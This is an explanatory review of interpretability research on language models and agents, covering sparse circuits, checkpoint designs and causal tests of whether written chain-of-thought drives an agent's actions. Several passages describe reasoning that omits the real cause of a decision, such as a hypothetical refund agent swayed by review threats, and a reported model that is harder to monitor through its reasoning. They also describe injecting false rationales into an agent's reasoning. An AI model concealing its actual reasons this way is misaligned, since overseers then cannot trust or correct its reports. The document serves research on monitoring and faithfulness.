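OpenAI researchers have tried to simplify a model's computation without naming any variables in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

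The researchers still had to find out what the units did. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task while every other unit was held at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

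One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its units detects an opening mark, another records which type it is, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

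The readable share of these models is hard to state as a percentage. All of their computation uses the sparse weights, but researchers understand only the circuits they have worked out. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They did not fully trace the bracket circuit, and their summary of it omits 59 units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models have simple individual explanations, far more than in an ordinary model, which offers some hope of faster progress.

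Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best models. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its internal states into those of an ordinary model. As a causal test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged.

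### Yang's case for checkpoints

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, a position paper without experiments, Yang (2026) argues that none of these approaches is right for agents whose actions cannot be undone. He proposes "generative interpretability", which requires a model to compute its output through several readable checkpoints. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate tool, and changing it must affect the rest of the computation. Ordinary neural networks can handle the computation between checkpoints. In his example, a customer-service model reaches a refund amount through a series of named steps, and a supervisor can inspect and correct the amount before the model continues.

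Yang considers this the weakest requirement that makes an agent auditable. He argues that post-hoc explanations come too late to stop a harmful output. But a tool developed after training can still run before the agent acts, as the edits to the Sokoban agent did. His stronger, practical objection is that many such tools are too large to run in a deployed model, and that the smaller ones handle one type of behavior at a time.

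He also rejects a model's written chain of thought, partly because an auditor can read it only after the model has produced it. But a supervisor can still read an agent's text before the agent acts. An agent issuing a refund, for example, may write hundreds of tokens before the payment command, and a supervisor can intervene before that command runs. The text may not reflect the model's actual reasons, but that is a separate problem.

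Yang argues that a single layer of concepts is not enough either, citing Basu and colleagues. But the model they tested had unnamed routes that bypassed its concepts, so their result does not establish whether the single layer or the bypass caused the problem. The Yelp classifier has a single layer and no bypass, and switching off a concept changed its classifications. Yang's argument about finding faults is more convincing, because if "overpriced" has the wrong value, a single layer gives no way to tell which earlier step went wrong.

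He argues that several checkpoints are needed, citing a theorem by Tomaso Poggio that he takes to show that any efficiently computable function can be built from a network of simple steps. The theorem does not show that a trained model uses those steps, or that people have names for them.

Yang, however, argues that making a whole language model readable would be too inefficient. A model can store many more concepts than there are numbers in its hidden state by letting the concepts overlap slightly, and giving every direction a single meaning would prevent this overlap. The inefficiency of weight-sparse models supports his argument. But when Gao and colleagues made their models larger without adding nonzero weights, both ability and readability improved, so the obstacle so far seems to be inefficiency rather than a fixed limit.

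Yang acknowledges that his proposal faces serious obstacles. It needs a vocabulary that covers every subject, and the Cyc project has been working on one since the 1980s without finishing it. Existing models of this type mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps for one kind of task, and nobody knows in general which steps should be symbolic and which neural.

### From single outputs to agents

No experiment with these language models tested an agent on a multi-step task. Madsen and colleagues steered passages of 128 tokens, Sun and colleagues classified or generated short texts, and Gao and colleagues studied choices between two possible next tokens.

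Steerling's concepts come after its main network and affect only its choice of tokens, so the main network never receives an edited concept. If an experimenter lowers "locked doors" while the robot writes one word, the edit can affect later steps only through that word. The robot might write "direct" and then turn back after rereading its notes about the lock. Short tests can miss this problem, but in a longer task the experimenter would have to repeat the edit at every step or make it in an earlier layer, where steering worked poorly before the additional training.

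The concepts may also be the wrong kind of variable for representing an agent's reasons. Madsen and colleagues' labels mostly record a passage's topic, and "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" share the topic of locked doors. Changing that concept's activation could make the robot more or less likely to mention locks without changing whether it treats this door as locked. Similarly, a refund agent might pay because this customer's parcel arrived damaged. To test whether that was its reason, an experimenter needs a variable for that fact, not one for damaged parcels in general.

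## The written reasoning of language-model agents

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A refund agent, for example, can write "this customer's parcel arrived damaged, so I should pay", which states the kind of fact that Steerling's topic labels cannot express. A chain of thought needs no predefined list of concepts, and anyone can read or edit it.

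A chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into either post-hoc or built-in transparency. The model writes it before acting and then uses it as part of the input when it acts, so the text is on the causal path to the action and no separate tool is needed to obtain it. But no designer fixed what the text must contain, and a model can often choose an action without writing anything first.

### Through the text and around it

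A language model computes each token from all the text before it, including what it has just written. Let x be everything the agent has received, r its reasoning and a its action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write the process in this form:

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | r, x)

The last factor contains both r and x, so information can reach the action by two routes:

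- through the text: x → r → a
- around the text: x → a

Suppose the refund agent receives an angry message and a photo of a crushed box. It writes that the parcel is damaged and pays the refund. It may have paid because of that sentence, or the anger may have affected the payment directly. Roy and colleagues' agents with re-routed decoders had the same two routes, and they hardly used the reports they got back. A language model may benefit more from its text, because it does limited computation per token and can work out intermediate results in writing.

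Experimenters can test the text in three ways.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | makes the model act without reasoning | the model also loses the chance to compute in writing |
| Replacement | substitutes other text and asks for the action | the new text may contradict what the model can see |
| Inserted error | changes one step and lets the model continue | the model may correct the error later |

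If removing the written reasoning leaves the action unchanged, the model can choose that action without the reasoning, but it may still follow the reasoning when it is present.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) gives the notation for an inserted error. The experimenter sets step k of the reasoning to a contradictory thought, do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and reruns the agent from that point:

a\* = f(q, {s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s\*ₙ})

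Here q is the query, and the agent rewrites every step after k. If the altered step reads "the parcel arrived intact", the agent might look at the photo again, write that the box is crushed, and still pay. Then the altered sentence had no lasting effect, although the later text may have had a large effect on the decision.

### A driving model with substituted reasoning

Lin and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto used replacement on a model that receives a camera image and an instruction such as "exit parking". The model writes its reasoning and then a decision such as "turn right". In about 5,000 test cases from underground car parks, they replaced the reasoning with one fixed text, which described a right-turn exit sign and ended with the decision to turn right. They did not change the image, the instruction or the model's weights.

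In another version, the model wrote its own reasoning and the researchers swapped only the direction words, so that "turn left" became "turn right". They repeated both tests on a task in which the model plans a path to a target, such as a parked car. The navigation score, F1, combines the share of the model's decisions that are right with the share of the right decisions that it finds.

| Reasoning | Navigation F1 | Average path error | Error at end of path |
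|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 3.17 m |
| Fixed text | 11.84% | 2.00 m | 3.48 m |
| Model's own, directions swapped | 16.80% | 1.88 m | 3.27 m |

The written reasoning had a very strong effect on navigation and a weak one on path planning, where even the fixed text raised the average error by only 9%. In a gentler test, Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding of equal length. The log-probability of the correct decision fell by 1.81 in navigation and by 0.09 in path planning. If these are natural logarithms, the reasoning made the correct decision about six times as likely in navigation, but only 1.1 times as likely in path planning.

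The swapped-directions test cannot show whether the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning, as Lin and colleagues infer, or merely matches words. In one of their examples, the altered text still mentions a left-turn elevator sign but ends with the decision to turn right. A model that copied the last direction would fail in the same way.

Both substitutions changed the decision written at the end of the text, so they are good evidence that the written decision affects the action, but limited evidence about the effect of the written reason. To test that effect, an experimenter would have to change the description of the sign and let the model draw its own conclusion.

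### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues also trained models to give the decision before the explanation. They tried this on the navigation task and, with a different model, on 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Training | Navigation F1 | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49% | 62.0% |
| Reasoning first | 72.14% | 67.1% |
| Decision first | 74.50% | 69.2% |

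These models were trained separately, so they differ in more than the order of their output. But Lin and colleagues also trained one navigation model on an equal mixture of the two orders. With the same weights, it scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first, so the order itself probably matters. Reasoning first did help a less extensively trained driving model, which improved from 63.73% to 68.89%. Nobody outside the company can repeat the driving experiments exactly, because the data are proprietary.

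Deciding before explaining is also faster. The reasoning averages 130 tokens and a navigation command takes three, so when no explanation is needed, the car can stop generating text after three tokens. But the explanation, like the output of a decoder, is then no longer on the causal path to the action. A supervisor also loses the chance to correct a mistaken reason before the car turns.

### Swapping reasoning between situations

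Replacing only the written reasoning doesn't show how much the rest of the input still influences the agent. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) varies the reasoning and the rest of the input separately. In its tests, an agent works with files, and each pair of histories differs only in whether a particular file is locked. The researchers gave the agent the history in which the file was locked, together with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. The table shows how often the agent moved the file.

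| File | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | none | 18 | 31 |
| Locked | none | 4 | 9 |
| Unlocked | its own | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | its own | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | from the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |

The baseline for the last row is the 45 and 41 moves of the unlocked file, since the agents often did something else even when they were free to move it. Against that baseline, the borrowed reasoning was almost as effective in the wrong situation as in the right one. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. The history still shifted the probability of the command, so it had a weak effect that did not pass through the written reasoning.

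In the rows with no reasoning, the agents still moved the unlocked file more often than the locked one, so they could use the lock without writing about it. But the difference was much smaller than with reasoning. Removing the reasoning and replacing it therefore both indicate that most of the lock's effect on the agents' choices here came through the text.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that the prompt and the written reasoning influenced the model's action more evenly. The study combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action, then forced the model to choose an action. When about 90% of the reasoning was included, the model's preferred action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of 396 control pairs in which the prompt and the reasoning favored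 the same action.

This corresponds to a q of roughly 0.7 for the robot that acts on its display with probability q. The estimate applies to those decisions and that model, and it might have been higher had the last tenth of the reasoning been included. Given only the first 10% of the borrowed reasoning, the model still gave the action that went with it an average probability of about 0.6 or more. Reasoning often begins by restating the situation, so the model may have taken its facts from the borrowed text instead of the prompt.

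### Training an agent to resist a wrong rationale

Acting on written reasoning is risky if the reasoning is wrong. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to judge actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. At each step of a successful run, they paired the expert's action with one proposed by the untrained model. The model saw the two in random order, reasoned about them and picked one. It earned the main reward for picking the expert's action, and no reward depended on what it wrote in its reasoning.

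They then tested the original and trained models on 400 new pairs under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned freely before choosing. In the second, it chose without reasoning. In the third, it received a plausible rationale for the wrong action, presented as its own writing, and completed only the choice.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with free reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
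| Accuracy without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Accuracy after the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Removing the original model's reasoning did not lower its accuracy, yet the model usually followed replacement text when it was supplied. These results are compatible because a model can follow the text even if it could choose without it. Unchanged accuracy also does not show that the choices stayed the same, since a model could choose differently in many pairs and still get the same number right. A removal test should therefore compare the choices pair by pair.

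Removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's score by 5.75 percentage points, a net loss of 23 pairs. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped, although the model also chose well without it.

The fall from 81.75% to 28.25% is harder to interpret because the original model often preferred the wrong action anyway, and in those cases a rationale for that action would not have changed its choice. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. The original model was right in 180 pairs when it reasoned freely and in only 9 after the wrong rationale, so it lost at least 95% of its correct choices. The trained model went from 346 to 203, a loss of at least 41%. By this measure, the training still made the model much less dependent on the text, but the injected text continued to influence it strongly.

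This conflicts with causal faithfulness, which fell because the trained model followed substituted text less often. That change also made the model safer in one sense, since an agent that can see a dirty plate should not put it away just because text describes it as clean. Causal self-talk trains agents to do the opposite and rely on their reports.

An agent can resist a false sentence in its reasoning by correcting it in writing. For example, it might look at the plate again, write "the plate is still dirty" and wash it. Its action then follows its final written reason, and a reader can see what happened. The agents in this experiment could not do this because they had to choose immediately after the injected rationale. When they chose correctly, the causal path to their choice bypassed the text, and the written reasoning supported an action they did not take.

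To better test whether robustness and causal faithfulness can coexist, an experimenter could insert an error into the agent's written reasoning, let the agent continue writing from there, record whether it corrects the error, and check its action against the corrected text. The experimenter could also change a reason that the observations don't settle, such as the reason for using one of two clean plates. The agent could then follow the new reason without ignoring anything it can see.

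The results also come from a model choosing between two listed actions. Liu and colleagues use this training as a warm-up, and their finished agents generate actions without a list of candidates, so they may not show the same resistance.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

An agent can act on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out what drove the decision. Suppose the refund agent sees the same photo of a damaged parcel in every case, but pays 90% of customers who threaten to write a bad review and 30% of those who don't (the numbers are invented). It writes that the parcel was damaged when it pays, and that the photo is unclear when it refuses. The threat affects which of these sentences it writes, and the sentence then determines whether it pays.

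If an experimenter swaps the sentences, the payment changes every time, so the text passes the replacement test, but it never mentions the threat. To find the omitted reason, the experimenter has to change the customer's message and check whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions the difference. Cheah and colleagues made the same comparison for explanations that a model writes after answering. This method works only for influences that somebody thinks to test.

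*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a hint directly into the reasoning of three models, let them continue, and counted how often an expected element still appeared in the answer. For each model, they generated 100 answers to each of 50 questions without a hint and with each of two types of hint, or 45,000 answers in all. They found that the inserted text affects answers and that the models don't acknowledge it.

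Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, a position paper without experiments, that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the output. This problem affects anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6.

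### Logs of many steps

An agent that rebooks a flight may search, compare fares, check a policy and call a payment tool, writing some reasoning before each step. An execution trace logs the agent's actions, tool calls and observations during such a run. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared these traces with feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output.

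The study used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. In the airline tasks, it marked the agent as losing track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones.

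For the attribution side of the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success in the airline tasks from the six labels, then used a method called SHAP to score each label's contribution. Alignment with the user's intent scored highest (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct use of tools (0.415). They conclude that attribution can summarize many runs, as this ranking does, but that locating the failure in a single run requires its trace.

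That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison put the attribution method at a disadvantage. The method received only six yes-or-no labels for each run, with no information about timing, so it could not have found the faulty step. The samples are also small, and the reported figures are not fully consistent. Chaduvula and colleagues report 28 successes and 22 failures in the airline tasks, but their percentages for the separate problems correspond to 31 and 19.

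The traces don't establish causes either. From the published percentages, 6 of the 16 runs with lost state succeeded, compared with 25 of the 34 others:

P(success | state lost) = 0.375

P(success | state kept) = 0.735

The paper's abstract describes this as lost state reducing the probability of success by 49%. But the data are observational, and a complicated booking could make an agent both lose track and fail. Incorrect tool calls, another of the six labels, were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), though presumably they don't cause success. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents with this label may have been attempting more complex interactions, and they accept that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

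A log records only the run that occurred, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the suspected step had been different. The last mistake before a failure may also be a consequence of an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a perception error that constrains the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure only after seven.

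To test whether a logged step caused a failure, an engineer has to change that step and rerun the agent from there. Suppose an airline agent misreads a travel date at step 3 and the booking fails at step 7. The engineer restores the agent and a simulated booking system to their state just before step 3, then runs the remaining steps 100 times with the correct date and 100 times with the wrong one. The runs with the wrong date are needed because the agent's output is partly random, so the booking might have succeeded on another attempt without the correction. If the booking succeeds 80 times with the right date and 10 times with the wrong one, the misread date greatly reduced the chance of success.

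The correction has to change every copy of the date, including any in the agent's notes or search results, just as an edit to a concept that a network stores in two places has to change both.
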